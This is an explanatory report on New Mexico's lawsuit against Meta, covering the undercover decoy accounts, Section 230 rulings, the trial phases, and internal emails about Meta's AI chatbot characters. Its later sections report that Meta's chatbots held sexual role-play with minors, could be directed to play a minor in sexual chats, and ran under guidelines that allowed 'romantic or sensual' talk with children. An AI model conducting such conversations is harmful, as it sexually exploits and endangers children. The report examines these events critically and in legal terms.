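# New Mexico v. Meta and the January 2026 pause on teen access to AI characters

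## The lawsuit, the courts and Meta's AI characters

On 23 January 2026 Meta, the company that runs Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters, which are chatbots with distinct personalities. Reuters' *Meta halts teens’ access to AI characters globally* (2026) reported that the suspension covered all of Meta's apps worldwide. On 2 February a jury trial opened in Santa Fe over the state of New Mexico's claims that Meta had failed to protect children on its platforms from sexual exploitation and other harms, and had misled the public about those dangers.

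The two dates are close together, which raises the questions of what the case alleged, whether AI chatbots figured in it, and why the pause came when it did.

New Mexico filed its lawsuit against Meta in December 2023. *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), an August 2026 briefing from the New Mexico Department of Justice, lists allegations of deceptive claims about safety, recommendation systems that steered minors toward predators and explicit material, a lack of effective age checks, and addictive design. The list, which the department presented as partial, does not mention chatbots. But a judge limited how people in New Mexico may use Meta's chatbots that same month, so they had become part of the case by then.

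The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026) notes that the pause also came the week before Meta was due to stand trial in Los Angeles, alongside TikTok and YouTube, over harms to children. The timing is therefore hard to tie to the Santa Fe case alone.

### AI characters and the Meta AI assistant

Meta's chatbots include AI characters and the Meta AI assistant, a general-purpose chatbot. The characters have their own personalities and are created by Meta or by users, and people talk to them inside the company's apps. *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025), a Meta blog post that the company updated to announce the pause, described the assistant as a source of "helpful information and educational opportunities" for teens.

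The pause applied only to the AI characters. Teenagers could still use Meta's AI assistant, with what the company called default, age-appropriate protections.

Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* cited earlier reports that some of the characters had held sexual conversations with teens. It also cited a Reuters story about an internal Meta policy document that allowed "sensual" conversations with underage users. Meta later said that language was erroneous and inconsistent with its policies.

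The judge's August 2026 order does not distinguish between Meta's AI characters and its assistant. It refers throughout to Meta's "artificial intelligence chatbots", a phrase broad enough to cover both. The judge therefore restricted a different set of products from the one Meta withdrew in January.

### The parties and the judge

New Mexico sued Meta through its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, who heads the New Mexico Department of Justice. The private law firm Motley Rice worked on the case with the department's lawyers.

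The defendant, Meta Platforms (formerly Facebook), is a Delaware corporation based in Menlo Park, California. Schuettler (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, put Meta's market value at $1.8 trillion and its revenue for the previous year at more than $200 billion. New Mexico is a small market for Meta, but teenagers there use its products heavily. Using Meta's internal data, expert witness Zachary Ward told the court that the state had 195,453 monthly Instagram users aged 13 to 17 in March 2024.

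Meta rejects the accusations. After the August ruling, it said it remained confident in its record of protecting teens and would keep fighting "claims that misrepresent the facts" (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). It also said it would appeal.

Bryan Biedscheid, chief judge of the state district court in Santa Fe, presided over the whole trial. His written decision, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), is the fullest public account of how the case proceeded. Two weeks after the state filed, Meta moved the case to federal court. Once the case was back in Santa Fe, Meta argued that the court lacked jurisdiction, and the court rejected that argument in June 2024.

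### The two claims and Section 230

The claims under New Mexico's consumer protection law, the Unfair Practices Act (UPA), concerned whether Meta's statements or omissions had given people an inaccurate picture of its platforms and their risks. A business that breaks the act faces civil penalties of up to $5,000 for each violation, which can add up quickly when the audience is large. The jury's total came to $375 million.

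Public nuisance is a claim that a defendant's conduct harms the community. New Mexico recognizes it in two forms. Under the common law, which judges have developed case by case, the state must show that the defendant unreasonably interfered with a right held by the general public. Under the state's nuisance statute, it must also show that the defendant acted knowingly and without lawful authority.

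A large number of victims does not by itself make a nuisance public. Biedscheid quoted an illustration from the Restatement of Torts, a summary of American law that judges often consult. Stream pollution is not a public nuisance merely because it deprives a hundred landowners of water for their own use, but it is one if it closes a public beach or kills fish that everyone has a right to catch. New Mexico courts have applied public nuisance law to a smoky junkyard, a leaking sewage plant and, in 1940, the unskilled practice of medicine. The claim could hardly cover an app if a public nuisance had to involve land, and Biedscheid relied on the 1940 decision to show that it does not.

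Abatement is the remedy for a public nuisance. A court orders the defendant to take measures, and sometimes to pay money, to stop or repair the harm. Unlike damages, which compensate for past harm, abatement addresses harm that is ongoing or highly probable. Such an order can require extensive work. After the city of Hobbs let contaminated water from its sewage plant drift toward nearby wells, a court told it to clean up the discharge, lay new water lines and connect customers for free. The New Mexico Supreme Court let that order stand in 1974. Courts elsewhere have also made defendants pay for repairs in advance, as a California court did with makers of lead paint. Biedscheid did the same when he ordered Meta to put $567 million into an abatement fund.

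Section 230 is the federal law that stood in the way of all this. It forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, and so shields companies like Meta from most liability for what their users post. New Mexico's courts use a three-part test, and a defendant is immune only if it meets every part:

- the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service;
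- the claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of information;
- another party provided that information.

According to the New Mexico Department of Justice, the state deliberately based its complaint on Meta's own conduct in designing and maintaining its products, rather than suing the company as a publisher. Biedscheid accepted that reasoning for the nuisance claim.

The test is hard to apply to AI characters. Meta's software generates a character's replies, so it is hard to say that another party provided them, though a user may have designed the character. Biedscheid did not have to decide this. In discussing Section 230, he addressed the design of the platforms and did not mention chatbots.

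### Why a jury and then a judge

Biedscheid divided the trial by claim. In phase 1, from 2 February to 24 March 2026, a jury heard the UPA claims. In phase 2, from 4 to 22 May, the judge alone considered mainly whether Meta's platforms had created a public nuisance and what abatement should follow.

Biedscheid noted this division in his ruling without arguing for it, but it is common in American law. Juries commonly decide claims for penalties or damages. Abatement is an equitable remedy, which a judge shapes to fit the circumstances. A jury could not have drafted the dozens of detailed instructions that Biedscheid eventually gave Meta.

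Biedscheid explained that the jury heard so little about the nuisance claim because the court, to avoid confusing jurors, kept most of the evidence on statewide harm and its abatement for Phase 2. The jury's instruction on the UPA focused on what Meta had represented to adolescents rather than on harm to New Mexico's population as a whole. Biedscheid then drew on the evidence from both phases, so testimony about chatbots in May could shape his order, but it came too late to affect the jury's verdict in March.

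### Other cases and the order of events

The jury in the Los Angeles trial blamed Meta for social media addiction, and the company appealed in July 2026, as ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reported. In August Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen its child-safety measures in a settlement with nearly all US states and territories. Schuettler named New Mexico and Florida as the exceptions.

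New Mexico's data privacy case against Meta is a separate lawsuit over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data. A jury found Meta liable in that case in September 2026. Another Santa Fe judge, Francis Mathew, ordered the company to pay $25 billion on 21 October, and Meta said it would appeal, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026).

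| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2023 | New Mexico files its complaint against Meta | First Judicial District Court |
| 18 December 2023 | Meta moves the case to federal court | First Judicial District Court |
| 9 January 2024 | New Mexico files an amended complaint | First Judicial District Court |
| 21 June 2024 | The Santa Fe court denies Meta's motion to dismiss | First Judicial District Court |
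| August 2025 | Meta says it is retraining its AI characters not to discuss self-harm, suicide and disordered eating with teens | Engadget |
| 17 October 2025 | Meta publishes its post on parents' oversight of teens' AI use | Meta |
| 23 January 2026 | Meta announces the pause on teen access to AI characters | Reuters |
| 2 February 2026 | Phase 1, the jury trial, opens in Santa Fe | First Judicial District Court |
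| 24 March 2026 | Phase 1 ends; the jury finds Meta liable under the UPA | First Judicial District Court |
| 4 to 22 May 2026 | Biedscheid hears Phase 2, on public nuisance | First Judicial District Court |
| July 2026 | Meta appeals the Los Angeles verdict | ABC News |
| 6 August 2026 | Biedscheid rules that Meta must abate a public nuisance | First Judicial District Court |
| August 2026 | Meta settles with nearly all other states | Schuettler |
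| September 2026 | A jury finds Meta liable in the separate data privacy case | ABC News |
| 21 October 2026 | Mathew orders Meta to pay $25 billion in the data privacy case | ABC News |

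## What New Mexico alleged in 2023

New Mexico sued Meta, its subsidiaries and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 5 December 2023. Attorneys general in other states had recently sued Meta too, mostly over addictive features and teenagers' mental health. Torrez's suit covered those subjects but concentrated on sexual exploitation. The Albuquerque Journal's *New Mexico attorney general sues Meta, alleging child exploitation* reported that his office began consulting experts in spring 2023, when mental health and privacy were also part of the discussion. The office turned almost exclusively to sexual exploitation in the last couple of months before filing.

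### The undercover accounts

Over several months in 2023, investigators in the attorney general's office opened Facebook and Instagram accounts for invented children aged 14 and under, to see what Meta's software would show them and who would contact them. These accounts provided much of the state's evidence. PhoneArena's *New Mexico lawsuit claims Meta is enabling child exploitation on its platforms* counted four accounts, each with a picture of a minor and an adult's birth date. The investigators used AI-generated profile photos, according to Engadget's *Meta faces another lawsuit over child safety*.

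The complaint described one decoy, Issa Bee, at length. Investigators presented her as a 13-year-old New Mexico girl and opened her Facebook account in August 2023. The account attracted more than 6,700 followers, most of them men aged 18 to 40. Men regularly posted messages about her looks, often with explicit photos, and one offered her $5,000 a week to be his "sugar baby". Others asked her to continue on WhatsApp, Telegram or Kik, or to meet offline, according to a report by The Verge.

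Some of what reached the account came from Meta itself. The Rio Rancho Observer's *‘Not safe spaces for children’: NM AG files suit against Meta, Zuckerburg* reported that, according to the complaint, Facebook recommended short videos to Issa that included sexualized images of teenage girls. The complaint also said Facebook offered her a professional account that would let her earn money from her own videos and receive gifts that fans had bought from Meta. These details mattered to the state's legal theory because no other user had chosen to show Issa the videos or make her the offer.

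Investigators also gave Issa a fictional mother, aged 40, whose profile suggested she was interested in trafficking her daughter. The mother's account reached Facebook's limit of 5,000 friends and had over 3,000 followers within three days, without any promotion. Another decoy joined a group for job seekers in New Mexico, where a member soon offered the supposed girl money to appear in a pornographic video. Torrez said his office had referred some of the recruiting attempts for possible prosecution.

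The investigators also tested Meta's reporting tools. Issa repeatedly reported a chat group that targeted girls aged 12 to 16. The group stayed active, and after her last report Facebook told her to leave it. When the account reported other posts and users, the complaint said, Meta answered that it had found no violation of its Community Standards. Several posts that investigators had reported were still online days before the state filed suit.

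The complaint also compared search results for content exploiting children. According to the Rio Rancho Observer, investigators' searches returned 19,900 results on Instagram and 15,900 on Facebook, against 646 on Pornhub and 30 on OnlyFans. The state concluded that certain exploitative content was more than ten times as prevalent on Meta's platforms as on the adult sites. The raw counts only weakly support that conclusion, because Facebook and Instagram hold far more material of every kind and a search result is not necessarily an illegal image.

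Four accounts also cannot show how often real children have such experiences. The decoys support the claim that an account that looked like a 13-year-old's could attract thousands of adult men within months, and that reporting the men might achieve little. Torrez made a broader claim to WBUR (2026), saying that the investigation had confirmed what whistleblowers were saying and calling Meta's platforms "the largest online marketplace for predators seeking to exploit children".

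In its first public response, which did not address the decoys individually, Meta said through spokeswoman Nkechi Nneji that it had disabled more than half a million accounts in one month for violating its child safety policies. It also said it employed child safety experts, reported sexually explicit conduct to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and made the Instagram accounts of users under 16 private.

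The decoy work continued after the state sued. Fortune (2024) reported in May that New Mexico had charged three men who allegedly used Meta's platforms to solicit sex from children. The men had contacted decoy accounts in an operation that began around the time of the lawsuit. According to *Lowest Hanging Fruit*, from the podcast Community Standards, a former Meta safety investigator separately posed as a 14-year-old girl on Facebook in 2023, and those findings became evidence in the case.

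### Meta's objections to the decoys

Meta's lawyer Kevin Huff attacked the investigation in his opening statement to the jury in February 2026. According to the Albuquerque Journal's *New Mexico claims Meta ‘puts profits over safety’ as trial begins*, he said investigators had deliberately bypassed Facebook's safeguards, for instance by listing Issa Bee as an adult. He also said that her picture showed a real woman, whom nobody had told it was being used. Investigators used the account to communicate with a man they already suspected of being a child sex predator, and he could have found the woman with a simple Google search.

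A spokeswoman for the New Mexico Department of Justice did not immediately respond to the newspaper's questions about this. Huff's account of the photo is hard to reconcile with the 2023 reports of AI-generated faces, unless investigators used more than one kind of picture. Either way, the photo is relevant to how the state treated the woman but has little to do with whether the results were reliable.

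A stronger objection is that Issa's account was registered with an adult's birth date. Meta applied its teen protections according to the age it had on file, so the account would not have received the private setting that Meta gave to users under 16. Issa's 6,700 followers are therefore weak evidence of how well those protections worked for teenagers who gave their real age.

But children also give false birth dates, as Huff acknowledged of those under 13, and the state alleged in part that Meta did too little to notice. Issa's photos clearly showed a minor. The adult birth date was a fair test of that allegation because it put the account in the same position as one opened by a child who had lied about their age.

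Some of the results do not depend on Issa's registered age. The fictional mother was meant to be an adult, and her profile, which hinted at trafficking, gained 5,000 friends in three days. A chat group that targets 12-year-olds breaks the rules regardless of who reports it.

### The amended complaint

New Mexico filed an amended complaint on 9 January 2024, while the case was briefly in federal court. It drew more heavily on Meta's own records. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Accused of Deception for Ads Next to Sexually Graphic Posts* (2024) reported that the complaint added evidence of ads for Walmart and the dating app Tinder appearing beside explicit material, including predatory imagery of children. The complaint also described tense exchanges between Meta and the advertisers, and argued that Meta had deceived them as well as the public.

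The state had blacked out many passages in the public version of the complaint. A less redacted version came out later that month. Fortune (2024) reported that the state cited Meta's internal documents as evidence of a "historical reluctance" to keep children safe. CNN's *Children targeted with sexually explicit photos on Facebook and Instagram, lawsuit claims* described a 2020 episode in which an Apple executive told Meta that someone had solicited the executive's 12-year-old on Facebook.

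According to KVIA, a Texas television station, the complaint also alleged that "People You May Know", the feature that suggests accounts to connect with, had offered adults the accounts of children who matched the adults' earlier searches. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone had told the Wall Street Journal in December that employees' concerns had prompted new work to avoid recommending teen accounts to suspicious adults.

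These documents were evidence of what the company's managers knew, which the state had to prove as part of its case. The undercover decoy accounts could show only what happened on the platform.

### The four counts

Counts I to III of the complaint alleged violations of the Unfair Practices Act, which covers deceptive and unconscionable trade practices, and count IV alleged a public nuisance. To prove deception, the Albuquerque Journal explained, the state had to show that Meta knowingly made false or misleading statements about the safety of its products. A practice is unconscionable under the act if, among other things, it takes grossly unfair advantage of a person's lack of knowledge, ability, experience or capacity, a definition that suits a case about children because they have less of all four than adults.

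The New Mexico Department of Justice groups its main allegations under the three UPA counts together:

- **Safety claims.** Meta told the public that its platforms were safe for children despite repeated warnings from its own employees and from outside experts. The complaint also attacked Meta's "prevalence" figures, its published estimates of how much harmful content users see. The tracking service Digital Policy Alert summarized the allegation as being that they materially underreported such content.
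- **Recommendations.** Meta's algorithms directed children's accounts toward explicit material, predatory adults and networks trading in exploitative content.
- **Age checks.** Without meaningful checks, adults could find, contact and solicit children with little difficulty.
- **Design for engagement.** Features built to keep people on the apps foreseeably harmed children's mental health.

The allegations depend on one another. A poor age check might be just a product flaw, but it becomes deception if the company tells parents the product is safe despite knowing about the flaw. The state could then use the same facts for its nuisance claim. Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico v. Meta, Inc. and Mark Zuckerberg* quotes the state's allegation that Meta had created and maintained a condition "harmful to the health and safety of thousands of New Mexico residents".

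The state asked for civil penalties, an order to change Meta's practices, the surrender of profits from them, and abatement of the nuisance.

### How the state pleaded around Section 230

Section 230 was the obvious obstacle. Strangers had sent Issa Bee the messages and posted the images that investigators found. If the state had sued Meta only for carrying that material, it would have treated the company as a publisher of what others provided.

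To overcome the immunity, the state needed to defeat Meta on only one part of New Mexico's three-part test. The state could hardly deny that Meta provides an interactive computer service, so it had to argue that its claims did not treat Meta as a publisher or that the information at issue came from Meta.

The deception claims fit that argument easily because the violation they allege is Meta's own statement that its apps are safe for children. What users posted still matters as evidence, since it helps show that the statement was false.

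For the design claims, the state argued that Meta, not its users, decided how to check ages, whom to recommend to whom and how long a feed should scroll. Axios (2025) described the theory as based on choices the company makes directly, as opposed to the content choices of third parties. The journalist Susan Montoya Bryan reported that the state's lawyers said in court they were trying to hold Meta responsible for its role in pushing out content through complex algorithms, not for the content itself.

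Meta answered that the content could not be separated like this. Third parties had posted much of the material New Mexico complained about, including sexual images, in breach of Meta's own rules. Legal Newsline's *Judge* (2024) noted that the company relied on a federal appeals court decision dismissing claims that Reddit let users access child pornography.

Meta's answer has some merit. A recommendation algorithm harms a child only through what it delivers, which in this case was usually another user's image or account. Choosing what to show people is also close to what publishers ordinarily do. The argument is weaker against the allegation about age checks, since deciding who may open an account comes before anyone has posted anything.

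Federal judges were dividing similar claims along these lines. In the case brought by many other states, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) held that the alleged campaign of deception about addiction and mental harm fell readily within state consumer law, and that some product features could plausibly count as unfair or unconscionable practices. But it called Section 230 "a fairly significant limitation" and dismissed part of the states' case. New Mexico's deception claims were therefore stronger than its claims about design.

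### To federal court and back

Meta first tried to have the case heard in federal court, moving it there on 18 December 2023. It relied on the rule that federal courts may hear claims that arise under federal law. New Mexico had pleaded only state claims, but Meta argued that they raised questions under federal laws on child sex trafficking and pornography.

Meta then asked the federal court to dismiss the case. In a filing of 23 January 2024, it argued that New Mexico lacked personal jurisdiction, a court's power over a particular defendant. Legal Newsline (2024) reported that Meta said it did no business in the state apart from running a data center, and that none of the alleged wrongdoing had happened there. Meta also said federal courts had refused jurisdiction where a media company merely allowed a state's residents to access its content.

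Judge Margaret Strickland sent the case back to Santa Fe on 5 February without ruling on any of that. She did so because the state's claims "do not require proof of a federal law violation". A practice could mislead consumers under New Mexico law even if it broke no federal statute.

The return to state court helped New Mexico because a New Mexico judge would now decide how the state's consumer and nuisance law applied to an app, and would apply the state courts' own test for Section 230.

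### The rulings on jurisdiction and Section 230

Meta filed a new motion to dismiss on 1 March 2024. At the hearing, its lawyers argued that the platforms were available worldwide, that users agreed to terms of service when they signed up, and that the state could not show Meta had aimed its activities specifically at New Mexico. Meta had also argued that the state's public nuisance law did not cover legal products, or injuries to individuals rather than to a right held by the general public.

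On 30 May, Biedscheid denied Meta's motion in full and rejected its claim to immunity under Section 230, but he dismissed Zuckerberg from the case. Torrez's office said it would keep assessing whether to name Zuckerberg again.

Bryan reported that the judge rejected Meta's jurisdiction argument at the hearing. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court later dated its denial of the jurisdiction motion to 21 June 2024, which is probably the date of the written order that followed.

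Bloomberg Law's *Meta Fails to Escape New Mexico AG’s Child Sex Abuse Lawsuit* (2024) attributed its account of the Section 230 decision to the New Mexico Department of Justice, the winning party. The department called the outcome historic, which was reasonable in one respect, because the decision allowed what it said was the first case in which a state attorney general had raised child sexual exploitation claims against Meta to go forward.

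The decision was preliminary. On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and asks whether they would support a claim. Biedscheid found that Section 230 did not prevent the state from trying to prove that Meta's algorithms steered predators to children, but he did not decide whether they had.

Meta maintained the defense and later sought summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Biedscheid denied all of its summary judgment motions on 12 January 2026 (New Mexico Political Report, 2026), so the jury trial could begin on 2 February. When Meta announced the pause eleven days after the denial, it knew that the judge would not end the case before trial.

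### Whether the complaints mentioned chatbots

Chatbots do not appear in the state's summary of its claims, in the long Albuquerque Journal and Rio Rancho Observer reports on the original complaint, in Legal Newsline's account of the amended complaint, or in the Tech Policy Press case summary. The only AI mentioned in coverage of the undercover investigation is the software that made the decoys' profile pictures.

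This is good evidence that chatbots were not a significant part of either complaint. A passing reference is still possible, since the original complaint was nearly 230 pages long, according to Bloomberg Law.

The omission is unsurprising given the dates. Meta introduced its first AI characters in September 2023, the month after investigators opened Issa Bee's account and just over two months before the state sued. It is unclear when Meta first let teenagers use the characters. Investigators studying how adults found children on Facebook and Instagram would have had little reason to look at such a new product, and the internal messages that came to light in January 2024 were written before it launched.

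Chatbots were apparently still outside the state's main allegations in August 2025. When Axios described Torrez's complaint that month, it listed the lack of age verification and design choices such as endless scroll. It treated the criticism of how Meta's AI chatbot interacted with children as a separate controversy, happening while Torrez built his lawsuit.

The state's theory could still cover chatbots. It concerned how Meta designed its products and what it told people about their safety, and Meta's chatbots are among those products. Biedscheid later placed his finding about chatbots under the heading of engagement features that encourage problematic interactions between adults and children.

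The May 2024 ruling also let the state proceed to discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. The two sides argued over discovery for months. In September 2024 the court granted New Mexico's motion to make the defendants preserve relevant documents, and in October the state asked the court to compel Meta to produce more. The state eventually obtained Meta's internal emails about chatbots through discovery.

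## The chatbot documents that came out before trial

On 26 January 2026, a week before the jury trial opened, New Mexico filed a set of internal Meta emails and messages about chatbots and minors. Those with dates are from January to March 2024, around the time the company released chatbots designed for companionship. In the documents, safety staff objected to romantic role-play, and other employees passed on what they understood Zuckerberg to want. Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages or memos the state cited.

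Two news investigations in 2025 had already shown that the chatbots could talk sexually with minors and that Meta's written rules permitted some romantic talk with them.

### The 2025 investigations

The Wall Street Journal published its tests of Meta's chatbots in April 2025. The main finding, according to Nusca (2025) in *Meta’s AI chatbots were happy to make things sexual*, was that the chatbots could engage in "fantasy sex" with users of different ages, including minors. Employees in several departments had raised concerns about this internally. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reported that a user could also direct a chatbot to imitate a minor and then have a sexual conversation with it.

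Meta's staff had argued in 2024 about two separate problems. A chatbot could play a romantic partner to a child, or it could play the child itself, with a user who might be an adult. Much of the later dispute over the messages comes from confusing the two.

The Journal also reported that Zuckerberg had wanted looser limits on the chatbots. A Meta spokesperson denied that the company had overlooked protections for children and teenagers, but Meta changed the chatbots' behavior after the article appeared. In May 2025, a coalition of 28 state attorneys general demanded answers from Meta. The Alaska Department of Law's *Attorney General Taylor Joins Coalition Urging Meta to Address AI Sex Exploitation* (2025) identified the product as the Meta AI assistant and described the "synthetic personas" that people could talk to through it.

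The second investigation concerned Meta's written rules. In *Meta let chatbots engage in inappropriate conversations with minors, Reuters reports*, Horwitz (2025) revealed on 14 August that Meta's official chatbot guidelines called it "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". A written guideline is harder to attribute to a failed safety filter than the Journal's results are, because someone at Meta had to draft it and others had to let it stand.

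Meta acknowledged that the document was authentic, said the language about children was an error, and removed it. A representative also told Engadget that the offending passages were hypothetical cases and did not represent actual policy. That second explanation is weak because reviewers learn what is allowed from the examples in a rulebook. An example that approves romantic talk with a child therefore works as a rule, even if the conversation is hypothetical.

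Senator Edward Markey wrote to Meta after the report, accusing the company of not revising the rules until Reuters published them. He had already written to Zuckerberg about AI chatbots in September 2023.

At the end of August, Meta announced new limits on its chatbots. According to a summary of a Verge article, *Meta tightens AI chatbot rules after Reuters findings on interactions with minors* (2025), the company would curb romantic and suggestive exchanges with teenagers, direct those who raised self-harm or disordered eating to expert resources, and restrict teenagers' access to certain AI characters. Meta called these measures temporary while it worked on permanent guidelines. Some later coverage overstated them as a pause on all teen use of the chatbots. Meta did not withdraw the characters from teenagers altogether until January 2026.

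### How New Mexico obtained the records

New Mexico could still request documents from Meta when the Reuters report appeared. Axios reported in August 2025 that Torrez was still collecting records from the company, although discovery had already ended in the large group of social media cases in California.

Business Insider's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit* described two motions in which the state accused Meta of refusing to turn over all of its chatbot records. The state also said Meta would not consent to a subpoena for Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher who claimed that the company's lawyers had interfered with internal research on youth safety. In emails that the state attached to its motions, Meta's lawyers replied that neither the chatbot documents nor Sattizahn's testimony was relevant, and that both requests went beyond an earlier court order.

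Meta told the court on 10 October, as it had argued before, that chatbots were irrelevant and outside the scope of the lawsuit. It called the request "entirely infeasible" with two months left for fact discovery and four until trial. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reported that the state won the dispute at a hearing on 7 November, though it was not yet clear which records Meta would have to produce.

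Meta's objection had some basis. Chatbots were apparently not a significant part of either complaint, and Meta had spent almost two years preparing to defend its recommendation systems and age checks. But the chatbots ran inside the same apps that the lawsuit was about, and in discovery a party can usually obtain documents that could bear on its claims, even if the judge later keeps them from the jury. The November ruling therefore did not decide whether jurors would see the chatbot documents.

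The decision set the Santa Fe case apart from the Los Angeles one. Axios expected no chatbot evidence in the California trials, which were about features such as autoplaying video and infinite scroll.

### The date of the filing

Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), datelined 27 January, first reported the messages. It said the documents were part of a filing "on Monday", 26 January, and became public that day. IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online* gives the same date in full. The state therefore appears to have submitted the filing on the day it became public.

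Creative Collaboration's *Court documents show Meta safety teams sent warnings about romantic AI conversations* (2026), a repost of a Mashable article, gives the date as Monday 28 January, but the 28th was a Wednesday. It also describes the communications as "unsealed", which would mean the court had previously kept them from public view. Reuters did not mention a seal, and neither account gives a separate date for the unsealing.

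The messages became public three days after Meta announced the pause, so press coverage of them cannot have prompted it, although Meta knew what it had handed over.

### The messages

The filing used Meta's internal vocabulary. "U18" meant a person or character under 18, and "GenAI" meant generative AI, the technology behind the chatbots. Employees used "AI companions" for the products that Meta calls AI characters. Reuters reported that the companions were released in early 2024, a few months after the first AI characters appeared.

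| Date | Writer | What the writer argued or reported | Whose view it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy | Making and marketing romantic under-18 AIs for adults was not "advisable or defensible" | Sinha's own |
| In reply to Sinha | Antigone Davis, global safety head | Safety staff should push to stop adults creating such companions, because "it sexualizes minors" | Davis's own |
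| February 2024 | An employee, name redacted | Zuckerberg wanted to block "explicit" conversations with at least younger teens, and to keep adults from romance with under-18 AIs | A colleague's account of Zuckerberg's position |
| 20 February 2024 | Unnamed author of a meeting summary | Zuckerberg wanted an approach "less restrictive than proposed", with emphasis on choice and "non-censorship" | A summary of Zuckerberg's position |
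| March 2024 | Two employees | Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls, and staff were working on romance chatbots that under-18s could use | Colleagues' account, partly relayed through GenAI managers |
| No date reported | Nick Clegg, head of global policy until early 2025 | Meta's approach to sexualized companions was unwise | Clegg's own |

Employees wrote the dated messages after New Mexico had sued Meta. In the filing, the state alleged that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected recommendations from its integrity staff, who work on abuse and safety, and declined to impose reasonable guardrails against sexually exploitative conversations with children. Some of the messages support that allegation much better than others.

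### Romantic and sexual role-play

Sinha and Davis were writing about adults who might create a romantic companion that was supposed to be under 18. The following month, in the report that Meta spokesman Andy Stone later relied on, an unnamed colleague wrote that Zuckerberg also thought adults should not be able to use under-18 AIs for romance. The messages suggest that Zuckerberg agreed with his safety staff on this question rather than overruling them.

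The repost of the Mashable article described Sinha and Davis as agreeing on safeguards against sexually explicit interactions by users under 18, but the lines Reuters quoted from them were about adults and fictional minors.

More than a year later, the Journal found overtly sexualized underage characters among Meta's chatbots. If the February message is accurate, the finished product was inconsistent with an instruction Zuckerberg had given. Meta may never have fully carried out the instruction, or its software may have failed to recognize such characters. Either is bad for a company that told parents its products were safe, but neither supports the accusation that its chief executive wanted those characters.

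The messages about what the chatbots could say to real teenagers are more damaging. According to Reuters' paraphrase of the February message, Zuckerberg wanted to block "explicit" sexual conversations with "at least younger teens". This did not rule out explicit conversations with older teenagers or non-explicit romantic conversations with teenagers. In March, two employees described work on "Romance AI chatbots" that users under 18 would be eligible to use.

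The guidelines that Reuters revealed in August 2025 set a similar limit, permitting romantic or sensual conversation. The similarity makes it harder to accept Meta's explanation that the wording was simply an error. Seventeen months before Meta disowned the wording, its employees were discussing romance for minors as something the company was building. The evidence is still thin, because it comes from an exchange between two people whose names and jobs Reuters did not give, and "romance" can mean anything from an innocent love story to sexual role-play.

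Clegg evidently expected the worse end of that range. He worried that sexual interactions could become the main way teenagers used the companions, and asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for". He also predicted an "inevitable societal backlash". His email is evidence that one of Meta's most senior executives saw the danger, but not of how teenagers used the chatbots, since he was describing a risk and the quoted lines contain no usage figures.

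The summary dated 20 February is the hardest to interpret. It says that Zuckerberg wanted to let adults "engage in racier conversation on topics like sex", which on its face has nothing to do with children. The phrase "less restrictive than proposed" is more useful to the state, because it means that someone had recommended tighter limits than Zuckerberg wanted. But the phrase's importance depends on what was proposed. If staff had proposed strict limits for everyone, he may have relaxed only those for adults, but if the proposal mainly concerned minors, the summary comes close to proving the state's allegation.

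### Parental controls

The conflict between Zuckerberg and his staff is much clearer on parental controls. In the March 2024 exchange, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off" but that "GenAI leadership pushed back stating Mark decision".

The employee was relaying what GenAI managers had said about a decision by Zuckerberg, so the account passed through at least two people before it reached the filing. Managers sometimes invoke a chief executive to end an argument, and the employee may not have known exactly what Zuckerberg had decided. The quoted lines don't include a reason for the decision. Meta might have considered its existing teen protections sufficient, or planned to add controls after release.

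Meta did not directly dispute the account. On 27 January a representative told Engadget that parents had "long been able to see" whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs on Instagram. The representative also pointed to the company's October 2025 plans for more parental control and to the pause, which would last until the new version was ready. But the employees in the 2024 exchange had wanted parents to be able to switch the chatbots off, which is a much stronger control than seeing that a conversation has taken place. Meta announced its plans for more parental control about nineteen months after that exchange.

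Stone replied to Reuters that the documents showed Zuckerberg directing that younger users have no access to explicit AIs and that adults be unable to create under-18 AIs for romantic purposes. The February message supports both points, but neither addresses whether Zuckerberg refused to let parents turn the feature off.

### Meta's charge of selective quotation

Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". On 27 January he also criticized Reuters in posts on X, which Daring Fireball's *Meta’s Response to Reuters Report on ‘Romance AI Chatbots’ for Teenagers* (2026) reproduced. He argued that the documents in the Reuters story contradicted its headline, which said Zuckerberg had "blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors". One of those documents, he said, described Zuckerberg as wanting to block explicit conversations with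 young people.

Stone had a point about the headline, which a reader could easily take to mean that Zuckerberg wanted chatbots to have explicit sexual conversations with children. The February message contradicts that, at least for younger teenagers. But Stone's paraphrase also favored Meta. He wrote of "young people" in general, while Reuters had reported a limit that might cover only the younger ones. Two employees also understood Zuckerberg to have rejected parental controls, which are a curb too.

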